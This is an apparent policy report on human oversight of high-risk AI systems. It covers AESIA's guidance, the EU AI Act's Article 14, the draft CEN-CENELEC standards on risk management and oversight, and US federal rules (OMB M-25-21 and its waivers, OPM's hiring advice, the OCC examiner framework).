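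Its most useful suggestion is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to test and train overseers before the system goes live. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor must notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. AESIA restricts the function to test environments because a deliberate error in real use could harm a patient. This goes well beyond a printed warning about automation bias, though overseers who know they are being tested may be more alert than usual.

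AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person finally did. A hospital could use these records to calculate how often radiologists overrule the software, as NIST also suggests. AESIA wants people to be able to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and accepts that a continuity plan may be needed to keep the service running.

The agency recommends more human approval than Article 14 requires. It usually advises having a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when the volume is high, and it is wary of letting actions take effect first and reversing them later. This is sensible for the aid system, because a family can wait for an official to check the amount, and a wrong refusal could leave it without money for food. It works less well for the pump. In AESIA's example, a doctor validates each dose before the patient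 receives it, but many modern pumps adjust insulin every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change. Dose limits, alarms and regular review would be more realistic.

The guide also lists 32 items that providers and deployers can document, including the level of autonomy the deployer has chosen and the procedure for interrupting the system. An authority could use this documentation to check whether an overseer had a real opportunity to intervene.

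### What "effective" oversight means

The Act does not define "effectively overseen", and researchers have proposed different tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as effective if it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, including harm that the overseers themselves cause. If a radiologist moves up five urgent scans that the software ranked too low, but delays three others by overruling correct rankings, those delays reduce the overall benefit of the oversight.

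*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes another test, drawn from earlier research, which sets four conditions for the overseer. The radiologist needs causal power, such as a working override, and epistemic access, meaning that she can find out what she needs to know about the system and the situation. She also needs enough self-control to act on her judgment, which exhaustion can undermine, and fitting intentions, such as wanting to protect patients.

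Article 14 aims to minimise risks, which is a result, but its detailed requirements concern what people can do. A provider can show that a system has an override button far more easily than it can prove that the button has prevented harm. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to reduce risks "substantially", but they concede that it is difficult to set a threshold when nobody knows what counts as safe enough.

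Laux and Ruschemeier show how hard this would be to enforce. Awareness of bias is a state of mind, and a single mistaken decision is seldom enough to prove automation bias. Re-creating the work in an experiment would usually cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider considers it fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's (30% against 40%), so the tool fails its provider's test. An overseer might still reasonably find the selection fair, since selecting one more woman would have reversed the result. EU discrimination law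 depends on context and does not bind the overseer to the provider's figure. If she lets the selection stand, nobody can easily tell whether she exercised judgment or simply deferred to the tool.

These problems are serious, but they mostly concern how well oversight works. An authority doesn't need a psychologist to establish that a hiring tool has no override or that an employer never trained its recruiters. To reduce the remaining uncertainty, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of known causes and remedies. A European standard covering human oversight is being drafted. Evidence from experiments will matter more than any definition for testing overseers.

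An open-ended word like "effective" can adapt to new technology more easily than a fixed list of required controls. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the five abilities assume a kind of control that is hard to establish over software agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) replies that people can oversee agents partly by setting limits in advance, which it considers compatible with Article 14. If watching an agent and reacting to its mistakes is not effective enough, the paper argues, the provider would have to build in the means to set such limits.

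### Responsibility for the overseer's mistakes

Critics also argue that oversight rules let companies blame the person overseeing the system. AESIA's guide gives this criticism some support because it describes final responsibility for a prediction or decision as inherent to the people who interact with the system. A recruiter who has 18 seconds to review each application may be able to do very little to prevent the errors she is held responsible for.

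Defenders of the Act can reply that Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual employee. If the recruiter misses errors because the screen is confusing or her workload is unmanageable, her failure may be evidence against the companies. This reply holds for the Act's own penalties, but it does not protect a radiologist from a negligence claim or a recruiter from dismissal, which other laws govern.

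The division of duties between the provider and the deployer is less satisfactory. Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that its causes include fatigue, workload and the social environment, which the deployer controls. They argue that the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported overseers should be read as covering automation bias too. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it, and meanwhile each company could blame the other.

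The provider may also protect itself by encouraging overseers to reject too many outputs. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, but not the opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A provider that fills the screen with warnings could more easily show that it took automation bias seriously, but if radiologists began to ignore correct rankings, the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients.

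Baum and Laux suggest dividing the work when the person who approves outputs is also the only available overseer. The recruiter could handle individual applications, while someone outside her team reviews patterns across thousands of them and a third person checks legal compliance. The reviewer might notice that recruiters almost never reinstate older applicants, which no recruiter could see from her own cases alone. Article 26 allows the employer to organise oversight this way but does not require it.

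## The European technical standards written for the AI Act

Articles 9 and 14 of the AI Act require residual risk to be "acceptable" and human oversight to be "effective", but define neither word. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for technical standards that turn such duties into requirements an assessor can check. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has finished its standard on quality management, but its standards on risk management and human oversight are still drafts.

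### From a legal duty to a checkable requirement

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically in logs but does not specify how long the logs must last. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* contains a sample of prEN 18229-1, JTC 21's draft European standard on logging. Under this draft, the provider uses a table to look up each hazardous situation it has identified. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must make sure the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

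A patient's death after a delayed scan is irreversible, and a hospital may need a year to investigate it. The supplier of the X-ray software would then have to plan for at least a year of logs. An assessor can check whether the supplier has done this far more easily than whether the logging is good enough in general. The supplier still has to judge which situations are hazardous and which harms are irreversible.

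### When the presumption of conformity begins

After JTC 21 writes a draft, national standards bodies comment and vote on it in a public enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows before CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity begins with that citation, not with publication. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which provisions of the Act.

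The European Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose an authority doubts that the company that screens job applications has an adequate procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the company follows a cited standard that covers such reports, the authority has to show that the procedure doesn't comply with the Act. Otherwise the company has to show that it does. The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so a standard on quality management would not help the company defend the accuracy of its rankings.

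EN 18286, on quality management, is the first of the Act's standards to reach this stage. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. October, which the European Parliament gives as the month of publication, is the month of the citation.

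The citation has little immediate effect because the high-risk rules start only in December 2027. It is also slightly uncertain which articles the citation covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. Before the standard was published, Adam Leon Smith wrote in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it would "hopefully" bring a presumption for Article 17. Providers should check the decision that cites the standard before relying on the standard.

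| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended on 11 November; seller's catalogue expects publication on 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft of May 2026; seller's catalogue expects publication on 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
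| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German comment period ended on 7 October |
| prEN 18282 to prEN 18285 | Cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment | In development |

The list of drafts comes from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. JTC 21 has recently reorganised the 18229 series. In February, Part 1 still covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation produces with the committee. The May draft on risk management still refers to that combined Part 1, so JTC 21's drafts are not yet consistent.

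### Why the ISO standards did not fit

The Commission prefers European standards to build on international ones. ISO/IEC 42001 was available from December 2023, but the Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 also declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

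The European drafts differ from ISO 31000 mainly in whose interests count. ISO 31000 defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the drafts define it by the probability and severity of harm, which means injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Bad publicity for the screening company would therefore not count as harm. An interference counts even if the person never notices it, so the company would have to consider an older applicant whom its tool unfairly ranked last without her knowledge, even if the company lost nothing.

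JTC 21 also changed the meaning of quality. In the international standard ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines it as compliance with the AI Act. Under this definition, a hiring tool that breaks the law has poor quality even if the employer is happy with how quickly it fills vacancies. CEN and CENELEC revised the draft before publication. For example, the final version applies mainly to providers of high-risk systems, as the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows.

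European bodies still draw on some of ISO's work. JTC 21 developed a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, in parallel with ISO and IEC, and it may support part of Article 12 if the Commission approves it. CEN and CENELEC also held an enquiry in early 2026 on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, though they do not intend to harmonise it under the Act. If they adopt it, its name will begin with "EN", like that of EN 18286, but following it will bring no presumption of conformity. Customers therefore need to check whether the Official Journal cites a standard, because the "EN" prefix alone does not establish that presumption.

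### The draft on risk management

JTC 21 based prEN 18228 on product safety, and the draft closely resembles ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Both require objective criteria for acceptable risk but don't specify acceptable levels, as the summary in iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* (2019) shows for ISO 14971. Both also exclude risks to the business. The X-ray supplier may already manage risk this way, but the screening company probably doesn't.

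The free sample from iTeh Standards contains the draft's introduction, scope, some definitions and the table of contents, but not the clauses that set out the requirements. According to the table of contents, those clauses cover risk analysis, evaluation, testing, control and review, followed by monitoring after the system is on the market.

The provider keeps its evidence in a risk management file, defined as the records and other documents that risk management produces. The X-ray supplier's file might begin with the hazard that the software misreads images from portable machines, followed by the supplier's estimate of the risk, the decision to retrain the model, the test plan and the results. An assessor could follow that hazard from its discovery to the evidence that the fix works. ISO's Statement of Applicability is organised by control, so it shows why an organisation chose an alarm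 but not necessarily whether the alarm dealt with a particular hazard.

#### Acceptability criteria

The draft has separate clauses on the policy behind the risk acceptability criteria and the process for setting them, and an annex of guidance on the evidence for them. But the provider chooses how much risk is acceptable. If it decides that misranking one urgent scan in 200 is acceptable, no figure in the draft rules that out.

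The provider must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means what the field currently accepts as good practice, not the latest experimental research. This could limit the provider's freedom. For example, if comparable products misrank one urgent scan in 1,000, a provider would struggle to justify misranking one in 200. The comparison is much less useful for a new kind of system, or when every product on the market is poor.

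The criteria still depend on a value judgment, even if they are called "objective". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) studied earlier versions of the Act and preferred the European Parliament's amendments partly because these made the values involved in accepting a risk more explicit. A supplier can measure how often its software misranks scans, but it cannot measure how many delayed patients are acceptable in return for faster treatment of the others. Objective criteria can at most make the supplier state its limit in advance and apply it consistently.

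Article 9 could be read as letting a provider evaluate foreseeable misuse and then do nothing about it. The draft standard, prEN 18228, helps with this ambiguity by having the provider set acceptability criteria for foreseeable misuse as well as for intended use. A note adds that the overall residual risk must be acceptable in both cases. For example, if hospitals are likely to run children's scans through software built for adults, the provider would have to bring that risk within its criteria too.

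#### Risk control and what remains

The clause on risk control has a "hierarchy", which presumably follows Article 9(5) in putting design first, then protective measures, then information. A useful clause would specify when a provider may move from one level to the next, and whether it may reject a feasible design change because of the cost. The public sample does not show whether JTC 21 has resolved these questions, which are the largest uncertainties in Article 9.

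After applying its controls, the provider evaluates each residual risk and then the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If the X-ray software has ten independent hazards, and each seriously delays one scan in 10,000, the provider might accept each one. But the chance that a given scan is seriously delayed is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. A hospital that processes 50,000 scans a year would have about 50 serious delays.

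Harms are harder to add up when they differ in kind. There is no agreed way to combine a delayed diagnosis with a breach of privacy, and the draft's headings do not show how providers should do it.

#### Fundamental rights

Product safety methods are better suited to injuries than to violations of rights. An engineer can estimate how often a brake will fail, and a manufacturer can defend a very low rate as acceptable. Whether an interference with a right is lawful often depends instead on whether it is justified. If a hiring tool unlawfully disadvantages older applicants, the company can't defend the tool by showing that it does so to only one applicant in 1,000.

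JTC 21's standard includes an annex on how protection varies between rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. The annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance but sets no requirements, so a provider could presumably follow the standard without following the annex.

The standards may also now do less to encourage consultation with the people affected. The October 2025 draft on quality management used a definition of "verification" taken from an earlier version of prEN 18228. A note to that definition listed ways to verify controls on risks to fundamental rights, including consulting potentially affected people or groups that represent them. The May 2026 definition no longer has that note. JTC 21 may have moved this idea to a clause outside the sample. If it dropped the idea, the screening company would have less reason to ask job applicants what they think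 of its tool.

### The draft on human oversight

About 13 pages of prEN 18229-3 cover oversight. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, shows which problems JTC 21 chose to address, but not what a provider must do about them or whether a given clause uses "shall" or "should".

The draft links oversight to risk management through a "reaction timeframe", presumably the time a person has to act before harm occurs. Article 14 contains no such measure. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung may survive for a few hours, so a radiologist who reviews the queue every hour has a chance to help, but an email to the day shift would be read too late. If the draft requires providers to compare the time available with the time an overseer needs, an assessor will be able to reject some oversight arrangements from the documentation alone.

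For other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, no person could react in time. A separate clause covers cases in which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. Its heading alone doesn't make clear whether the clause requires other safeguards, such as limits that people set in advance, or only requires the provider to document why nobody can intervene. The second would give people much less protection.

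The draft divides oversight measures into three categories.

| Category | Example for the X-ray software | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A senior radiologist rereads a sample of last week's scans | It comes too late for those patients |
| Alert-triggered intervention | An alarm calls a radiologist when a scan has waited four hours | Nobody acts if no alert sounds |
| Continuous monitoring | A radiologist watches the queue all night | Attention declines |

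None of the categories consists of approving each output before it takes effect, and Article 14 does not generally require this either. The exception is remote biometric identification, for which the draft has a clause on technically preventing the use of unreviewed identifications. Another clause covers the reviewers' independence. For example, a system might hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, so that the second cannot simply copy it.

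Alerts also need a suitable trigger. If the X-ray software alerts the radiologist only when its confidence in a ranking is low, it will give no warning about a scan that it misranks with high confidence. An alarm based on waiting time works in both cases.

Too many alerts are also a problem, and the draft has a clause on "overload and conflict". If a system produces 60 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check, one overseer needs two hours to check each hour's alerts. A provider can calculate this before selling the system. "Conflict" in the heading could refer either to two overseers who give opposite instructions or to an overseer with other duties.

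#### Measures left to the deployer

Article 14 lets a provider leave oversight measures to the deployer. The draft sets conditions for this and has a clause called "Limitations on residual risk". That clause might stop the X-ray supplier from calling a high error rate acceptable on the assumption that every hospital will employ an extra radiologist at night. It might instead only require the supplier to tell hospitals which risks remain. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German engineering association, somewhat supports the stricter reading because it describes oversight as a risk control that the provider must implement and verify.

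The standard will do less for hospitals themselves. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service. The Commission's request does not cover Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties, so a hospital that follows the standard will gain no presumption that its overseers are competent and well supported. The gap that Laux and Ruschemeier identified in the deployer's responsibility for automation bias therefore remains.

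#### Tests and controls

The draft has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. For example, a provider could give two groups of radiologists the same 50 urgent scans, one group without the software and the other with rankings that wrongly put all 50 near the bottom. If the first group missed five scans and the second missed 15, the wrong rankings would have caused about ten of the second group's misses.

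The clause probably does not describe a test in such detail. It starts on the same page as the clauses on awareness of automation bias and interpreting outputs, so it must be short. The contents list does not show whether providers must test real users, how many they need or what result would count as a failure. Without a pass mark, a provider could run a weak test, find a serious bias and still claim to have followed the clause.

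The draft's treatment of people's power to intervene should be easier to check. It has a separate clause for each of four functions, which an assessor could try out as follows:

- Disregard: ignore the software's ranking and confirm that work can continue.
- Override: move a scan up the queue and confirm that it stays there.
- Reverse: restore an application that a hiring tool has rejected.
- Safe state: stop the software and confirm that the radiologist still sees every waiting scan.

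An assessor can perform each of these checks in a few minutes without deciding whether the overseer has good judgment. The checks show that a person is able to intervene, but not whether anyone will.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

Although harmonised standards are voluntary, many companies will follow them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, argues that rules with this much influence need democratic safeguards. In a complaint to the European Ombudsman, it said that a few large companies dominate the drafting of AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committees' minutes to the public.

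The complaint relies on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it annulled the Commission's refusal to release several harmonised standards to the public. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, noting that the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for the process seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law.

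In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely and assess each standard before citing it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, including some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts. The European Parliament and member states can object to a standard even after the Commission has cited it. But the Commission also described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and said it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements. It had earlier told the campaign group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

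These checks do test whether a standard matches the Act. They address the complaint about influence much less well, because the Commission cannot easily detect a dominant company if it does not know whom the experts work for. JTC 21 has made some effort to find out who takes part, and 146 of its 195 eligible participants answered a survey in spring 2025. The Ombudsman asked in April for a meeting with the Commission by mid-June (Anjinho, 2026), but she does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December.

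#### Whether private bodies are deciding questions of rights

The EESC, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society, wants standards to remain technical tools that do not regulate matters such as workers' rights. Its paper *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* also calls for more support for trade unions and civil society to take part in standardisation.

JTC 21's draft on risk management sets no acceptable level of risk. It leaves that question, the most political one, to the provider, which is a private body like JTC 21 and has a financial interest in the answer. A person whom a hiring tool rejects has no say in the decisions of either body. A public authority would be accountable for the levels it set, but it would need different levels for X-ray software, hiring tools and every other use. The draft's approach is defensible as long as the authorities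 are willing to challenge a provider's criteria. The presumption of conformity makes such challenges harder, because a provider that followed the prescribed process can argue that the authority must prove it wrong.

#### Access to the text

According to DIN, the German edition of the draft standard on risk management costs at least €173.40, and the one on human oversight at least €105.20. The X-ray supplier can easily afford this, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what protection the standards offer would have to buy several of them.

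The public has better access to a standard while its draft is open for comment. A JTC 21 presentation to the Council of the EU describes the consultations as open to all interested parties. BSI let people read and comment on the human oversight draft, and the Greek standards body put the full quality management draft on its public portal. This partly answers the objection, but it helps people who want to influence a future standard more than those who want to check the final text years later.

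#### The missed deadlines

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed the two organisations for the "long-overdue standards".

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on measures to speed up the work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that small groups of experts who were already active would finish some of the drafts, and that a draft that passed its enquiry could be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would then deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) defends the measures as exceptional and temporary, and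 says the enquiry remains open to everyone. Even so, if a trade union found a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard might be published before the flaw was fixed.

The first standard, EN 18286, did not take the shortcut. Its draft failed the enquiry in January 2026 because too few national bodies voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the EU's population. JTC 21 had to work through 1,288 comments, and a formal vote followed in June. The national bodies' votes are therefore a real check on drafts, though they also take time.

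The screening company may have less than six months to adapt its tool to the risk management standard before its duties start in December 2027. iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date. The Commission cited EN 18286 about eleven weeks after publication. If CEN and CENELEC meet the March date and the Commission takes as long again, the presumption will begin in mid-June. If the draft fails its enquiry, as the quality management draft did, the company may have to start its conformity assessment without the standard.

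## US federal rules for government agencies and banks

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU AI Act, but two federal authorities go further than NIST's voluntary framework. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs government agencies on the president's behalf, requires them to apply seven safeguards when they use AI for important decisions, though an agency can waive these for itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has no such list. Its framework is not binding, but it guides examiners who can question a bank about its AI and press for changes, and a bank can't easily ignore them.

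### Which AI counts as high-impact

OMB set out the agencies' duties in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-25-21. It covers AI that executive agencies, including independent regulators, use themselves, but not national security systems. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules on high-impact AI.

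AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, their health and safety, their access to things such as jobs, credit and public services, or certain critical assets. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding on benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs.

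Suppose a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital uses the X-ray sorting software. The software would be presumed high-impact if its ranking largely determined who waits. An official who thought it was not high-impact would have to explain why in writing to the department's chief AI officer, a senior position every agency must fill. The chief AI officer could reject that conclusion at any time.

### The seven minimum practices

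An agency must apply all seven practices to each high-impact use. Several of them have qualifications that leave the agency some choice.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system before use and plan how to reduce its risks | An agency without access to the code or data can use other tests, such as checking the system's answers |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights | None for the assessment as a whole |
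| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it periodically for harmful effects | "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the people who operate the system | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe | Fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
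| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "when appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment on the system | "where appropriate" |

M-25-21 defines the duty of human oversight much more vaguely than Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists what an overseer must be able to do. The veterans' hospital would need some form of oversight, but the memo does not specify whether a radiologist must be able to overrule a ranking. OMB accepts that people cannot approve every action in advance, so a safety mechanism that must act immediately may do so by itself if the agency develops another suitable form of oversight.

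The impact assessment combines a required safeguard with a documented risk response. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must read any comments and sign. M-25-21 sets no criteria for acceptable risk, so the official could sign even if the reviewer objected that the software often misranked children's scans. However, the agency must stop using the AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible".

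### Waivers and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. This duty is stricter than NIST's advice to stop when a risk becomes unacceptable, because it does not depend on how dangerous the agency thinks the system is. If the veterans' hospital had never trained its staff on the software, it would have to stop using the software even if every manager considered it safe.

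The chief AI officer can avoid this result by waiving one or more of the practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For example, if the hospital had a backlog of 400 scans, it might argue that switching off the software until the hospital finished its impact assessment would endanger more patients than leaving it on.

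The second ground is more open to abuse, since an agency short of staff could argue that almost any safeguard impedes its operations. The chief AI officer also has a conflict of interest, because the job includes promoting the use of AI. To limit these risks, OMB bars the officer from delegating the decision. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. These checks make a weak justification more embarrassing for the agency, but nobody outside the agency has to approve the waiver before it takes effect.

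Agencies' waiver policies differ. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. Such a directive can make a department's own additional protections easier to remove, although it cannot widen the grounds for waivers in M-25-21.

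Pilot programmes are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices to a pilot where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out. M-25-21 sets no numerical limit on scale or duration, so a hospital could run a pilot for three months or perhaps a year.

OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21 by early December 2026. Its later memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers agencies' contracts to buy large language models and expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

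### How agencies have complied

Compliance has been uneven. Agencies had to publish plans for following M-25-21 by 30 September 2025, but around that date FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found only about 20 plans. FedScoop also asked 28 agencies about the April 2026 deadline. Its article *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* names six that met the requirements: the Labor Department, NASA, Veterans Affairs, the State Department, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

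Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy had two high-impact uses in operation, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. According to FedScoop, it reclassified both as not high-impact in April, leaving it with none. This freed the department from all seven practices, though the change may well have been correct, because an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

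The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported no high-impact uses. An agency may report none because it has no such AI or because it did not look properly. There is some reason to doubt the SBA's report. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, as Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had also criticised the SBA over AI. The SBA backs loans to small businesses, and loan applications are among the areas where OMB presumes that AI is high-impact.

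Agencies that do classify a system as high-impact may still keep poor records. A Treasury watchdog found that the Internal Revenue Service did not consistently track how it evaluates data-quality checks for its high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). A reviewer would therefore have trouble establishing whether the data behind those models was fit for use, though the finding doesn't show that the models were inaccurate.

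Outsiders can check some of this because *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires most agencies to list their AI uses every year and provide information about waivers. But an inventory shows only how an agency has classified its systems, so it is a poor way to find misclassified ones.

Human oversight also requires enough staff. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). M-25-21 does not generally require a person to approve each output, so the remark is not an admission that the department broke the rules. But an agency without enough staff to approve decisions may also struggle to monitor its systems or hear appeals.

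### Whether a human reviewer takes a system out of the rules

The main way to avoid the seven practices is now to say that an AI's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that most AI in hiring is not high-impact, including AI that helps to evaluate individual applicants. OPM reasoned that the output is generally not a principal basis if an official "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the logic and adopts the AI's work (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*).

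This is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, under which AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". OPM responds that oversight alone does not remove a system from the high-impact category. In its view, the important point is that the official's independent review gives the decision a separate justification.

That is a fair distinction if the review is independent. Suppose 800 people apply for a job and the tool recommends 40. If an official reads all 800 applications, the tool may have had little influence. If she reads only the recommended 40, nobody has independently reviewed the other 760, and the tool was the principal basis for rejecting them. Even for the 40, automation bias may lead her to defer to the tool's recommendations without noticing.

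OPM's approach is also somewhat circular, because an agency avoids the practices by relying on human review, but those practices include the training and monitoring that could show whether the review works. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Alder that summaries and recommendations about a candidate would logically have a large influence on the decision. He welcomed the clearer instructions but said many agencies had used similar reasoning in their inventories.

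OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the advice was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Some probably were too cautious, since software that drafts a job advertisement hardly needs an appeal process. His defense is much weaker for software that evaluates applicants. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, keep that software in the high-risk category even when humans are involved.

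### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) regularly inspect how banks manage risk. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 November, is a guide to help them evaluate banks' AI.

"Super intelligence" in the title is the term that the September executive order, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), substituted for "artificial intelligence". The OCC defines it as the technologies that the law previously called AI, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term would therefore cover a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens, not only machines that outperform people. The definition may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*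 (Stanciuc, 2026).

The framework mainly concerns generative AI and software agents. In April, the OCC (2026) and two other regulators issued separate guidance on model risk for older kinds of models, such as conventional credit scores. Like the framework, that guidance is not enforceable.

The OCC says it does not intend to regulate through the new framework. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and banks do not have to use it to assess their own AI. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. For example, if an AI agent approves bad loans, the bank should manage that as credit risk.

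#### Risk tiers and human involvement

The framework includes a method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers, which the OCC describes as illustrative. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority to act the bank has delegated, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

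AI uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on what the AI can do by itself, more direct human oversight and more independent checks. A bank applying this principle might make the following choices, though the framework would not require them.

| Use of AI | Effect of a mistake | Oversight the bank might choose |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting internal memos | Staff can correct it before anyone relies on it | The person who asked for the memo edits it |
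| Refunding card fees of up to $50 | Small and reversible, but the agent may repeat it thousands of times | An employee monitors the refunds and can pause the agent |
| Refusing loans | Serious for the customer and difficult to undo | A loan officer reviews each refusal before it takes effect |

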